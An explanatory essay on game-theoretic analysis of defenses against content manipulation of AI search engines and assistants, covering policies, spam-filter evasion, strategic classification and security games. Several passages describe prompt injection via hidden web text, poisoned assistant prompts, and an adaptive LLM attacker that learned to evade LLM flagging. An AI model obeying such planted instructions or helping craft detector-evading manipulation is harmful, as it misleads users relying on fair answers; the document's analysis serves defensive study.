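# Predictable AI Defenses Against Content Manipulation: A Game-Theoretic Analysis

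## Content manipulation, published defenses and the games used to study them

AI search engines and assistants answer a question by retrieving documents and giving them to a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which writes the reply. Most of the documents come from outside parties, such as shops, reviewers, newspapers and people on forums. Some of these parties earn money when the answer favors them, so they write to influence it. A content manipulator writes or places text to change what an AI system says, ranks or recommends. The companies that run these systems demote suspicious text, ignore it or decline to process it, and they publish many of their rules for doing so, which manipulators can also read. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is a way to predict what manipulators will do next.

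Changing an AI answer can be easy. PPC Land (2026) reports that in May 2025 search marketers noticed that a company could publish an article on its own website naming itself the best in its category, and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, would repeat the claim. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, a BBC journalist later got several AI tools to repeat a false claim that the journalist had won a hot dog championship. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps an organized network that produces content for AI answers. Such content can influence an answer even if no person reads it, whereas older search spam raised the rank of pages that people might then visit.

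### Two sellers and a search engine

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell coffee grinders, and a shopper who wants a good one asks an AI search engine which to buy. The engine compares the two grinders using what it finds on the web, so both companies are tempted to manipulate the comparison. The company that runs the engine, called the operator, makes the decisions on the engine's side and wants answers that people trust. Honest publishers, such as a magazine that tests grinders or the owner of a coffee forum, want the engine to find and cite them.

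Alder has two broad ways to influence the answer. One is prompt injection, which is text inside a document that an AI system treats as an instruction instead of as content. This can happen because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the shopper's question and the retrieved pages as one run of text. Alder might hide an instruction on its product page in white letters on a white background, so that shoppers wouldn't see it. Companies already try a similar technique for commercial gain. Microsoft's *ai recommendation poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts include instructions to remember a company as a source worth recommending. Microsoft saw attempts against several assistants, and their success varied by platform and over time.

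The other way is generative engine optimization, which means writing content so that AI answers feature it. Much of this is harmless. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a system that prompts leading language models to explain their source preferences, condenses the explanations into rules and rewrites pages to fit them. The rewritten pages gained prominence in the answers, and the answers stayed useful. Google (2026) publishes a guide for site owners who want to appear in its AI features. Researchers often divide the field by intent. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), for example, separates "white-hat" optimization, which cooperates with the engine, from "black-hat" injection of malicious content.

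A detector can examine a page's text but not the writer's intent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a helpful rewrite and a prompt injection use the same channel, since both change the words the engine reads. The survey proposes to tell them apart by truthfulness, disclosure, whether the rewrite preserves the meaning, and the absence of hidden instructions. A program can check only the last of these from the page alone, and not always easily. Any defense will therefore make some mistakes, and the harm they do depends on how the operator responds to a detection.

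### Penalty, discounting and refusal

An operator that finds manipulative text can impose a penalty, which leaves the punished site or product worse off than if the text had never existed. It can discount the text, which means ignoring it and taking no further action against the party it favors. Or it can refuse, which means the system stops processing or declines to answer.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 shoppers a day ask about grinders and the two products are equally good. The table leaves out Alder's cost of planting the text, which equals what 2 sales bring in.

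| What happens | Alder's sales | Birch's sales | What the shopper gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody manipulates | 50 | 50 | A fair comparison |
| Alder's text works | 70 | 30 | A comparison tilted to Alder |
| The operator penalizes Alder | 20 | 80 | A comparison tilted to Birch |
| The operator discounts the text | 50 | 50 | A fair comparison |
| The engine refuses to answer | 30 | 30 | No comparison |

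Discounting leaves Alder where it started, less what it spent on writing the text, and Birch gains nothing from the detection. A penalty hurts Alder more, but it also gives Birch 30 unearned sales, which is a problem if Birch planted the text. A refusal to answer hurts everyone, including the magazine whose test the answer would have cited. If Alder posts the text in a forum, a penalty on the site hurts the forum's owner, and Google acknowledges in its spam policies that owners often do not know about spam that users have posted.

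Real systems use all three. Google's site reputation policy applies either a penalty or something close to discounting, depending on where the user is. The policy covers outside content placed on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's reputation, such as a casino page on a medical site. For users outside the European Economic Area, Google may take a "manual action" after human review, which can lower the pages in the results or remove them. For users inside the area, it may instead treat the pages as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits. The pages can then lose the benefit of the site's reputation, but Google doesn't also penalize them.

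It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an engine is discounting manipulated content or penalizing it. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a measurement by the search consultant Lily Ray on 100 queries about business software. Some brands had published "best of" lists with themselves in first place. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left the brand out of the recommendation 83% of the time. This looks like discounting, since the engine used the page but ignored the brand's ranking of itself. Ruling out a penalty would also require knowing how often the engine would have recommended those brands if they had never published the lists. Ray works with companies that Google has demoted, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

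According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025), the Bing search engine uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to flag potentially harmful material, such as self-harm, violence and hateful speech, in queries, prompts and generated responses. Bing may then refuse to show the generated answer or send the user to ordinary search results. The classifiers would probably not flag a boast about coffee grinders, though they might flag other text on the same page.

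### What the companies publish and what they keep back

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam at the top of its search policies. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition covered deceiving users or manipulating the search systems into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls this a clarification that the policies apply to all of Google Search. PPC Land also found no new rules, and says the change applies existing ones (on hidden text, mass-produced pages, paid links and so on) to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, Google's more conversational search interface. The new wording covers only AI answers inside Google Search, not assistants in general.

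Google also publicly warns that sites that break its rules "may rank lower in results or not appear in results at all". It detects violations through automated systems and, where needed, human review. Anyone can report a site, and since April 2026 Google has stated that it may use such reports to take manual action, so Birch can at least try to draw a reviewer's attention to Alder.

In 2024, Microsoft added a rule to Bing's webmaster guidelines against placing prompt injections on web pages. Sites that break it risk "demotion or even delisting", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. Search Engine Journal reported that a February 2026 rewrite expanded this brief mention into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. The new introduction, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A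 Bit)*, adds a penalty specific to AI answers. A site can become less eligible for "grounding", the step in which the system picks the sources for an answer.

The companies do not publish how they recognize manipulation. Google names one of its tools, an AI-based system called SpamBrain, and announces notable improvements to its spam detection, but these announcements do not always reveal the target. PPC Land notes that Google never specified what its March 2026 spam update was aimed at. Google is just as vague about timing. When asked about self-serving lists and similar tactics, Google's John Mueller said the systems would catch up eventually, according to Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*.

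The secrecy is deliberate. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). She was objecting to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. The judgment requires Google to give qualified competitors the spam score of every page in its index, under a license that restricts them from passing the data on. Reid worries that the scores could leak. Spammers often buy or hack respectable websites and fill them with spam, and leaked scores would show them which sites Google trusts.

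The order has not yet taken practical effect. In May 2026 the judge declined to suspend it during the appeal, reasoning that any data sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026). Google can renew its request closer to that date. Both sides have since asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### The vocabulary of games

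A player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome. Alder is a player because it chooses between an honest page and a page with planted text, and the operator is a player because it chooses a response.

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. If Alder's text works, Alder's payoff is 68, which is the 70 sales minus the text's cost of 2.

A best response is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others do. Suppose that Birch is honest and that the operator catches planted text half the time. If the operator discounts the text it catches, Alder averages 60 sales by planting text, or 58 after costs. Alder would get 50 by being honest, so planting text is its best response. If the operator penalizes Alder for the text instead, the average drops to 45, or 43 after costs, and honesty is the best response.

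In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the operator discounts planted text and catches all of it, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to be honest, because a seller who planted text would lose 2 and gain nothing.

A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. If the operator can run a slow, careful check on only one page in five, it can pick those pages at random so that Alder cannot put the text on a page the operator never checks. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

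In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. Leaving aside the cost of writing, Alder and Birch play such a game as long as they divide a fixed 100 shoppers. A refusal makes the game no longer zero-sum, since both sellers then drop from 50 shoppers to 30. The contest between Alder and the operator is not zero-sum either, because both lose if a mistaken penalty buries a good grinder.

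In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. Here, the operator publishes a rule against planted text, and Alder reads it before deciding what to write. Commitment means binding oneself in advance to a policy that others can observe, but real policies leave the operator some discretion. Google says that violators of its policies "may" rank lower, and it reserves the right to act against spam that its list does not mention. A model in which the operator always does exactly what it has announced is therefore a simplification.

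Search researchers have used game theory for some years, mostly to study honest publishers. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes a model by Ben Basat and colleagues in which publishers choose what topics to write about and only the top-ranked document for a query earns a reward. The textbook rule is to rank documents by their probability of being relevant. This rule works well when each document covers one topic. When documents can cover several, publishers respond to the rule in ways that reduce variety on the web, and a ranking with some randomness does better. The model measures this by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best result that selfless cooperation could reach. It assumes that the search engine has perfect knowledge of relevance and that whatever suits publishers also suits users. Neither assumption holds when a publisher is manipulative, so the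 result is at most a hint that predictability can be a disadvantage.

### What an attacker may know

How well Alder can plan depends on what it knows about the defense, and three different things can hide behind that phrase.

Alder may know the policy, which is the rule that sets the consequence of a finding. It can read most of Google's and Bing's policies online.

Alder may also know how the detector works: which signals count, how much each one weighs, and how high a score must be before the operator acts. The operator keeps these details secret, but some can leak through use. Kurland and Tennenholtz observe that rankings are the only signal publishers have about an undisclosed ranking function, and that publishers respond by imitating whatever ranks well. Alder can do the same with planted text by posting variants and watching which ones survive. According to *Optimizing Visibility in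 Generative Engines*, a source's visibility shifts with the engine, the date, the location, the wording of the question and chance in how the model writes. A bad week for Alder could therefore reflect a penalty or ordinary variation. This noise slows Alder's learning, but nobody set its probabilities to counter manipulation, and Alder can average much of it away with enough queries.

The outcome of a particular random draw is also separate from the published odds. If the operator checks one page in five at random, Alder could know that fraction and all of the detector's code and still not know whether its own page will be checked today. Much imprecise discussion of "predictable" defenses confuses the two.

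An operator deciding how to respond to manipulative text, and how openly to do so, must answer two questions. Does a predictable response invite reverse exploitation, in which someone deliberately triggers the defense to harm someone else? And if attackers can read the policy and gradually learn what the detector catches, does it help to randomize the defense or to have different vendors use different defenses?

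## How manipulators adapt to a detector they know

Suppose Alder has worked out exactly how the search engine's detector scores a page. It can then try evasion, changing manipulative text so that the detector misses it. Researchers first studied evasion in email. Early spam filters scored messages by the words they contained, and this worked well until spammers began adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation.

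### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that gives every word a weight. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so "free" might have a positive weight and "syntax" a negative one. The filter adds up the weights and treats the message as spam if the total is above a threshold. The threshold is high if losing a real email is much worse than letting spam through.

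The method is naive because it treats words as independent. The word "syntax" lowers the spam score of an advertisement for pills as much as that of a note between linguists, and a spammer can exploit this by adding such words.

Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and a delivered message earns something. If the filter would catch a message, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers its score to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call this set the "minimum cost camouflage". Suppose that a message is 3 points over the threshold, that adding any word costs 1, and that the two most useful words lower the score by 2 and 1.5 points. The spammer needs both words, so the disguise costs 2. If delivery is worth more than that, the spammer uses the disguise, and otherwise sends the message as it is. When changes have different costs, finding the cheapest set is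 a hard combinatorial problem, but rounding the weights makes it possible to find a good approximation quickly.

The filter's designer can reason backwards from this. When a message arrives, the adjusted filter computes which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. If $A(x)$ is what the spammer sends in place of message $x$, the chance of seeing message $x'$ among spam becomes

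$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

The chance of seeing $x'$ among legitimate mail stays the same, because in this model only spammers alter their messages. A message that scores just below the threshold and contains the two most useful words now looks suspicious. A message that looks like undisguised spam becomes less suspicious, since a competent spammer would have disguised it.

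Dalvi and colleagues tried this on two collections of email. One, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer earned 20 for each delivered message. In one scenario it paid 1 for each word it added, so about 20 added words would cancel its earnings from a message. In another it paid 0.1 for each added character, and in a third it paid 1 for each word it replaced with a synonym. Without any disguises, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. The table shows the results with disguises, when discarding a legitimate email counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

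| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adds words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 extra words, every spam message got through the ordinary filter. Adjusting the filter undid almost all of that damage, but it helped less when the spammer used synonyms. The ordinary filter also wrongly discarded two legitimate messages, while the adjusted one discarded none when the spammer added words and one when it used synonyms.

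This recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knows every weight in the original filter. The designer knows that the spammer will choose the lowest-cost disguise, and has training data that no spammer has tampered with. Most importantly, the spammer doesn't expect the filter to change, so the spammer disguises messages against the old filter and the designer moves last. Dalvi and colleagues admit that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think each side can make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption unrealistic and study an attacker who must reverse-engineer the classifier.

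When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, with a spammer who could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The words the spammer added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. After the spammer dropped them, they became signs of legitimate email again, and a round later they were once more useful to add. Cycles like this are common in games whose only equilibria are in mixed strategies.

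### Choosing a filter that expects gaming

After a search engine operator deploys a detector, publishers usually have weeks or months to adapt to it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this order of play as a Stackelberg game and look for classifiers that still work when everyone can see them.

The first player, called Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. The second, called Contestant, studies the classifier and may then alter its own features before Jury applies it. In one example, a school wants to admit promising students. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, but if the school used that number, parents could buy books and leave them unread. Jury therefore wants its decision to be correct for Contestant's original features.

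Both players know the cost function $c(x, y)$, which gives the cost of changing from $x$ to $y$. The contestant receives a payoff of 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. The contestant's best response is therefore to do nothing if the classifier already accepts $x$, and otherwise to make the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than 2.

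Hardt and colleagues get their main result for costs that they call separable, which have the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

In the simplest case $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same, and each state has a single value. Moving to a state with a higher value costs the difference, and moving to a lower one is free. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The cost need not be money. A spammer can delete a link in a second, but a scam message is worth much less without its link, and that loss is the cost of the change.

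Separable costs make Jury's problem easier. Suppose the lowest tag on any state that Jury accepts is 70. Everyone who finds it worthwhile to reach 70 will get in, so Jury loses nothing by accepting all states with a tag of 70 or more. The best classifier is therefore a cutoff on the tag. To find it, the algorithm takes labeled examples, predicts who would get past each candidate cutoff, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as Jury likes to the best that any classifier could achieve against contestants who play their best response.

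Even the best classifier may perform poorly. If the seller of a worthless coffee grinder can copy everything on a good grinder's page at almost no cost, no cutoff will separate the two pages. The result also depends on the form of the costs. For costs in general, finding a classifier that is close to the best is NP-hard, even when the costs behave like ordinary distances, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

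Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assigned a difficulty to each change a spammer could make, high for removing links and phone numbers and low for writing more words. Their classifier beat a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming, even when there was only a little gaming and the true difficulties differed from the assumed ones. But the researchers simulated the gaming, and they describe the exact values they assigned as "rather arbitrary". The test shows that the method can work despite moderate errors in those values, but not how actual spammers would have reacted.

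### What a stricter threshold costs honest publishers

Unlike the spam model, in which only spammers alter their text, strategic classification allows anyone to do so, including people who deserve to pass. A small example with invented numbers shows why deserving people might have to.

Suppose a search engine gives every page a quality score between 0 and 1, and a page deserves to pass if its true score is above 0.5. At first the engine passes any page whose score reaches 0.5. Passing is worth 1 to the publisher, and faking costs 4 per unit of score. A publisher will therefore spend at most 1 on faking, which raises the score by at most 0.25, so any page with a true score above 0.25 can pass.

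The engine can fix this by raising the threshold to 0.75. A page with a true score below 0.5 would then need a boost of more than 0.25 to pass, and passing isn't worth that much manipulation.

| True score | Deserves to pass? | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | Fails, since faking would cost 1.2 | Fails, since faking would cost 2.2 |
| 0.4 | No | Passes after faking, at a cost of 0.4 | Fails, since faking would cost 1.4 |
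| 0.6 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Passes only after faking, at a cost of 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

The filter now classifies every page correctly, provided that publishers of good pages manipulate them too. A magazine whose grinder test has a true score of 0.6 must put 0.6 units of effort into padding the page with whatever the search engine rewards, or the filter will reject the page.

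Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as the average minimum cost of getting accepted, taken over everyone who deserves acceptance. In their version, the score is the probability that someone deserves acceptance, so 0.5 is the most accurate threshold if nobody fakes. Assuming that a bigger improvement in the score always costs more and that lowering the score is free, they prove that when people fake, any threshold more accurate than 0.5 also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate threshold, which is the solution to a Stackelberg model, has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering.

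An operator can choose a threshold in between, as Milli and colleagues recommend. Suppose that true scores in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, 25% of all pages pass without deserving it and the burden is zero. At 0.75, no undeserving page passes and the burden is 0.25 per deserving page. At 0.6, the share of undeserving passes falls to 15%, while the burden is only 0.04. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore removes two fifths of the mistakes while imposing about a sixth of the full burden, because the change affects few deserving pages and each of them needs to raise its score only a little.

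Publishers may also pay different amounts to raise their scores. Milli and colleagues show that if one group faces higher costs for the same change, raising the threshold widens the gap between the groups. Someone with money can buy followers, for example, while others have to attract them. Suppose the owner of a coffee forum has no marketing staff and pays 8 per unit of score instead of 4. With a true score of 0.6, the owner would need to spend 1.2 to reach 0.75, which isn't worth it, so a threshold that was perfect at a cost of 4 now excludes a good page.

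In practice, manipulators may need time to learn what a classifier rewards. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. When knowledge spreads like this, they suggest raising the threshold gradually, so that honest people don't face a stricter standard before the gaming starts.

The analysis so far assumes that effort spent on raising a score benefits no one. But if the easiest way for the magazine to raise its score is to test more grinders, readers benefit from that effort. Whether they do depends on what the detector scores highly, which is harder to know when the detector is a language model.

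### When the detector is a language model

A naive Bayes filter has a list of words with known weights, so a researcher can estimate how much a manipulator loses by making each change. A language model classifies the page as a whole, and nobody can list all the features that affect its output, let alone estimate the loss from changing each one. Alder can have another language model rewrite its page for almost nothing, so its main loss is the persuasive force that the page loses when it becomes less blatant, which the operator can't observe.

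*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) reports that researchers usually model the effort of manipulation as a Mahalanobis distance, and it questions whether manipulators are as rational as the standard model assumes. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two points are, adjusting for how much the features vary and how they are correlated. It is a poor measure of the effort needed to change a text. Deleting the word "not" from a review takes little effort and reverses its meaning, while rewriting every sentence in a calmer tone may leave the meaning intact.

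A threshold can fail if the engine misjudges the cost of faking. Suppose the engine sets its threshold at 0.75 because it estimates that faking costs 4 per unit, but the true cost is 2. Manipulators can then add up to 0.5, so every page above 0.25 passes, including the bad pages the threshold was meant to stop. Good publishers below the threshold also have to pay to reach it.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove how bad this can get for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the spam filter does. For any two cost functions that weigh the features differently, however slightly, there is a population on which some linear classifier makes no errors under the first cost, but every such classifier is wrong half the time under the second. They construct that population to be as unfavorable as possible, so the result doesn't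 conflict with the milder results on Apontador. They propose choosing the classifier whose worst result across a set of plausible costs is least bad. This protects the operator only if the true cost lies in the set, and a very wide set leads to a very cautious classifier.

The cost of manipulation may also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models costs that depend on the operator's earlier decisions in ways the operator can't fully predict. For instance, lax oversight can lower the cost of later manipulation.

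Language models raise a second difficulty because text can influence them without containing any instruction. A detector that finds every prompt injection can still miss a product description that a seller has worded to make the model rank it higher. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studied such tuning with 13,746 shopping requests, each paired with ten Amazon listings. Five language models ranked the listings, and the researchers measured how far a listing moved in the ranking after another model rewrote it.

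Rewriting a listing can raise its rank without any trick. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 to make a description more likely to rank highly, the listing rose by about half a place on average. Rewriting a listing in the style of an advertisement lowered it by more than one place with every ranking model.

The researchers told the ranking models to rank products with manipulative descriptions lower and to list any product whose description looked questionable. They then tried fourteen openly manipulative styles, including fake reviews and embedded commands to rank the product first. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of these attacks, and the products dropped in the rankings. The other three models were more lenient.

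In the next test, the attacker was a language model that adapted. It revised the rewriting instructions over six rounds to make listings rank well and avoid the flag, using feedback from four ranking models. It started from three manipulative styles and one harmless one. On average, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points and the rank improved by 2.2 places. The change was clearest for the style that relied on extreme superlatives. At the start, all five models flagged it every time, and GPT-5 moved the listing down by about four places. By the end, no model flagged more than 8% of the rewrites, and GPT-5 moved the listing up by half a place, although the attacker had never queried GPT-5.

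Bagga and colleagues conclude that the gains came from better content and not from manipulation, because the optimized instructions had shifted toward sober, factual prose and told the rewriter to avoid exaggeration. The instructions support that conclusion, but the flag rate is weaker evidence because the same models flagged and ranked the listings. If a description misled a model about a product's quality, the model could easily fail to flag it. Three volunteers checked 100 rewrites for faithfulness to the original listing and gave them an average of 91 out of 100, but those rewrites came from instructions that had no manipulative aim.

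In the terms of the spam game, the easiest way to disguise Alder's boast is to replace it with a calm paragraph full of specifics. The shopper gets a better page if those specifics are true. If they are false, the detector can no longer use an exaggerated tone to identify them.

### A limit on filters that rewrite

An operator can clean up inputs instead of classifying them, by placing a program in front of the language model that rewrites anything dangerous and passes the rest along. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a wrapper and proves that, under certain conditions, it can't make every output safe.

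They treat prompts as points in a space. Each prompt $x$ has a score $f(x)$ that measures how far the model's behavior departs from what its designers want. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$ and unsafe if it is above. The wrapper $D$ turns each prompt into another prompt. The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The space is connected, which means that it is in one piece, and any two different points in it have neighborhoods that don't overlap (mathematicians call this a Hausdorff space).
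- The score changes continuously from prompt to prompt, and there are both safe and unsafe prompts.
- The wrapper is continuous, so similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- The wrapper leaves every safe prompt exactly as it is.

Under these assumptions, at least one prompt with a score of exactly $\tau$ passes through the wrapper unchanged, so the wrapper can't bring every prompt below the threshold. The "trilemma" is that a wrapper can't be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every prompt safe all at once, although any two are possible together.

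A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own score, and put the threshold at 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 alone, including those as close as 0.499 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it must therefore leave 0.5 alone too. The general proof has the same structure. The prompts that the wrapper leaves alone form a closed set, meaning one that includes its own edge. This set contains the whole safe region, so it also contains that region's edge. The edge can't be empty, because the space is in one piece and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, and every prompt on the edge scores exactly $\tau$. Bhatt and colleagues checked the full theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

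As they point out, a prompt exactly at the threshold may do no harm, so they prove a stronger result under further conditions that limit how abruptly the score and the wrapper can change. If the score rises on the unsafe side faster than the wrapper can pull it down, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. If the score is equally steep in every direction, this result does not apply.

To see whether the conditions can occur in practice, the researchers scored 82 kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and applied a smooth defense. According to the theorem, three kinds had to remain unsafe, and all three did. But the researchers had designed the defense to hardly lower the prompts' scores. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a defense that someone would want to use meets the conditions. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, never went above the threshold of 0.5, so the theorem didn't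 apply to it.

Text is also discrete, so Bhatt and colleagues show that any finite set of observed scores fits some continuous function to which the theorem applies, and they prove a separate result for finite sets. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every other prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. An operator defending against content manipulation may want this. To discount a hidden instruction on Alder's page, the wrapper has to produce the same output with the instruction as without it. The output then no longer shows that anyone attempted an attack, so the operator has to record the attempt before the wrapper runs.

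Bhatt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover training the model to behave safely, changing its architecture, filtering its outputs, combining several defenses or having people review the results. It also excludes systems that may reject an input outright, as well as blocklists and classifiers with a sharp cutoff, which aren't continuous. In the example on the line, a wrapper that sends every number from 0.5 upward to 0 makes everything safe but creates a sudden jump at 0.5. A search engine that demotes pages below a quality threshold and an assistant that refuses to answer make the same kind of jump. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompt injection is unstoppable, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

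A wrapper that meets the conditions still lets borderline text through, and manipulators who know the threshold have an incentive to write it. In strategic classification, they do only enough to pass. Bhatt and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold so that behavior at the boundary is harmless, such as a polite refusal. That is harder for an engine that ranks coffee grinders, because a barely acceptable sentence may be enough for Alder to move ahead of Birch.

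## What a defender gains or loses by publishing its policy

Whether a defender gains by publishing its policy depends on what it publishes and who reads it. A manipulator who knows a detector's threshold can write text that narrowly avoids being flagged, which is a reason to publish as little as possible. But police forces plan patrols on the assumption that attackers are watching, and in some games the defender does better because attackers can observe its policy.

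### Checkpoints that attackers can study

Economists first used Stackelberg games to describe two firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that can commit to a quantity before its rival moves can earn much more than if both choose at once. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses a stronger kind of commitment, in which the leader commits to a probability for each action and later draws one at random, so the follower knows the probabilities but not which action is drawn.

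In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a computer can quickly find the best odds for the leader to commit to in a two-player game with known payoffs. For each action the follower might take, the program looks at the odds that make this action the follower's best response and finds the ones that give the leader the highest payoff. It then picks the best of these results.

Los Angeles International Airport was an early user of the idea. Police there can set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and send out bomb-sniffing dogs, but they can't cover everything at once, and anyone can watch the roads. A program called ARMOR therefore randomizes the schedule, using odds that should work even if an attacker has learned them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes ARMOR and a similar program that assigns air marshals to flights.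 Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) write in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that models of cybersecurity often make the defender the leader too, on the assumption that attackers observe defenses and react. A search engine operator with too few reviewers for its pages has much the same problem as the airport police.

### Why publishing the odds can't hurt

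By the main theorem, a leader that commits to a mixed strategy before the other player moves can get a best payoff at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves.

The leader can always commit to the odds it would have used in the equilibrium it likes best. Every action the follower took in that equilibrium is still a best response to those odds. If the follower breaks ties between best responses in the leader's favor, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and committing to other odds may give it more.

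This requires several things:

- The follower learns the odds and responds in its own interest.
- The leader can't go back on the odds.
- The follower doesn't see the draw before acting.
- When two actions pay the follower equally, it picks the one the leader prefers.

The leader can usually do without the last condition by shifting its odds slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants. Von Stengel and Zamir analyzed games without this condition in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004). They found that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single value in all but exceptional games, and that this interval is at least as good for the leader as its set of Nash payoffs. They extended the result to a wider class of games in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010).

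The theorem fails for a leader who can commit only to a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper, while a player who commits to choosing each option with probability one third breaks even on average. The equilibrium strategy is mixed, so a leader who can't commit to probabilities can't use it, and the first step of the proof fails.

In a Nash equilibrium, the manipulator already has correct beliefs about the defender's odds, even if they are unpublished. The theorem therefore compares publishing the odds with leaving competent manipulators to work them out. It doesn't cover the case where manipulators fail to guess the odds, in which secrecy can be better for the defender.

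### One reviewer and two kinds of page

An invented example shows how much the odds can matter. An operator has one reviewer, who can guard either pages about expensive products (type A) or pages about cheap ones (type B). The operator loses 6 when manipulation succeeds on type A and 3 when it succeeds on type B, and the manipulator gains the same amount. The reviewer stops all manipulation of the type they guard.

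If the operator announces that the reviewer always guards A, the manipulator attacks B and the operator loses 3. If it announces that the reviewer always guards B, the manipulator attacks A and the operator loses 6. The operator can instead publish a probability $p$ of guarding A. It then loses an average of $6(1-p)$ if the manipulator attacks A and $3p$ if the manipulator attacks B. At $p = 2/3$, the average loss is 2 for either attack. At any other $p$, one of the two attacks causes a larger average loss.

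Keeping these odds secret wouldn't help against a manipulator who can work them out. In the Nash equilibrium, the reviewer guards A with the same probability, the manipulator attacks A a third of the time, and the operator again loses 2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best odds to publish in a two-player zero-sum game are also the equilibrium odds, so publishing them neither helps nor hurts.

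If the draw itself leaks, the manipulator will attack whichever type the reviewer isn't guarding that day. The operator then loses 3 on two days out of three and 6 on the third, an average of 4. Always guarding A loses only 3, so an operator that can't keep its draws secret shouldn't randomize here.

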